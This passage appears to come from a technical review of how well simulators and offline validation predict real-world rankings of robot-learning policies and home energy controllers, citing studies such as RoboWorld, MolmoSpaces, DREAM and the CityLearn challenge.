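where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator reverses policies $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. The same formula works for TriFinger's methods. On the weak-and-expert lifting data, the simulator put AWAC above CRR and IQL, but on the robots it was 14 points below CRR and 8 below IQL. The largest violations are 14 for AWAC, 14 for CRR, 8 for IQL and 0 for the other two, which average 7.2 points. On the expert pushing data, the result is zero.

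Recent simulators for robot arms agree closely with real tests. *RoboWorld* (2026) presents a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras would show after each action. Its ranking of eight policies had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the ranking on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between its simulated results for picking up objects and results from 752 real RoboArena tasks. For opening and closing things, the correlation was positive but less certain, because there were fewer real trials.

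Smaller tests provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt real scenes in simulation and ranked three policies correctly on both of its tasks, which random guessing would do once in 36 tries. The simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low, so the simulator predicted the ranking better than the rates themselves. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked one task with three policies, and the two that succeeded in simulation also succeeded in reality. According to the paper, a larger check would require rebuilding the exact textures, objects and camera positions of many scenes.

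High correlations are also easier to get when the policies differ widely in quality. This affects offline validation too, since more demonstrations can both lower a policy's error on held-out data and raise its success rate on the robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) therefore also compares policies trained on equal numbers of demonstrations, a harder comparison that an engineer needs when choosing between two good methods.

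In the energy trial, MPC had the lowest simulated bill by almost €9, but its measured bill was the highest of the three conventional controllers, by about €1. Much of the loss came from software mistakes. After one meter failure, for example, the program read old measurements in the wrong order, forecast solar power at midnight and charged the car too fast. When the team reproduced such errors in the simulator, MPC's bill rose from €157.8 to €165. The rule-based controller and TreeC needed fewer inputs and had no similar errors.

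The nearest evidence for CityLearn comes from its 2022 Challenge, where Ruddick and a colleague entered versions of MPC and TreeC. These came sixth and seventh, scoring 0.840 and 0.853 respectively (lower is better). In the test houses, the two methods' bills differed by less than 1 percent. Challenge entries controlled only batteries and had a different objective, and two methods are too few to establish a correlation between scores and bills. The top five entries used reinforcement learning only in combination with MPC or fixed rules.

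CQL's results show that rankings can change before any hardware is involved. It was far ahead on NeoRL when policies were chosen using the simulator, and it worked well on the computer, but it never learned to lift TriFinger's cube, even after Gürtler and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings. That failure was as clear in their simulator as on the robots.
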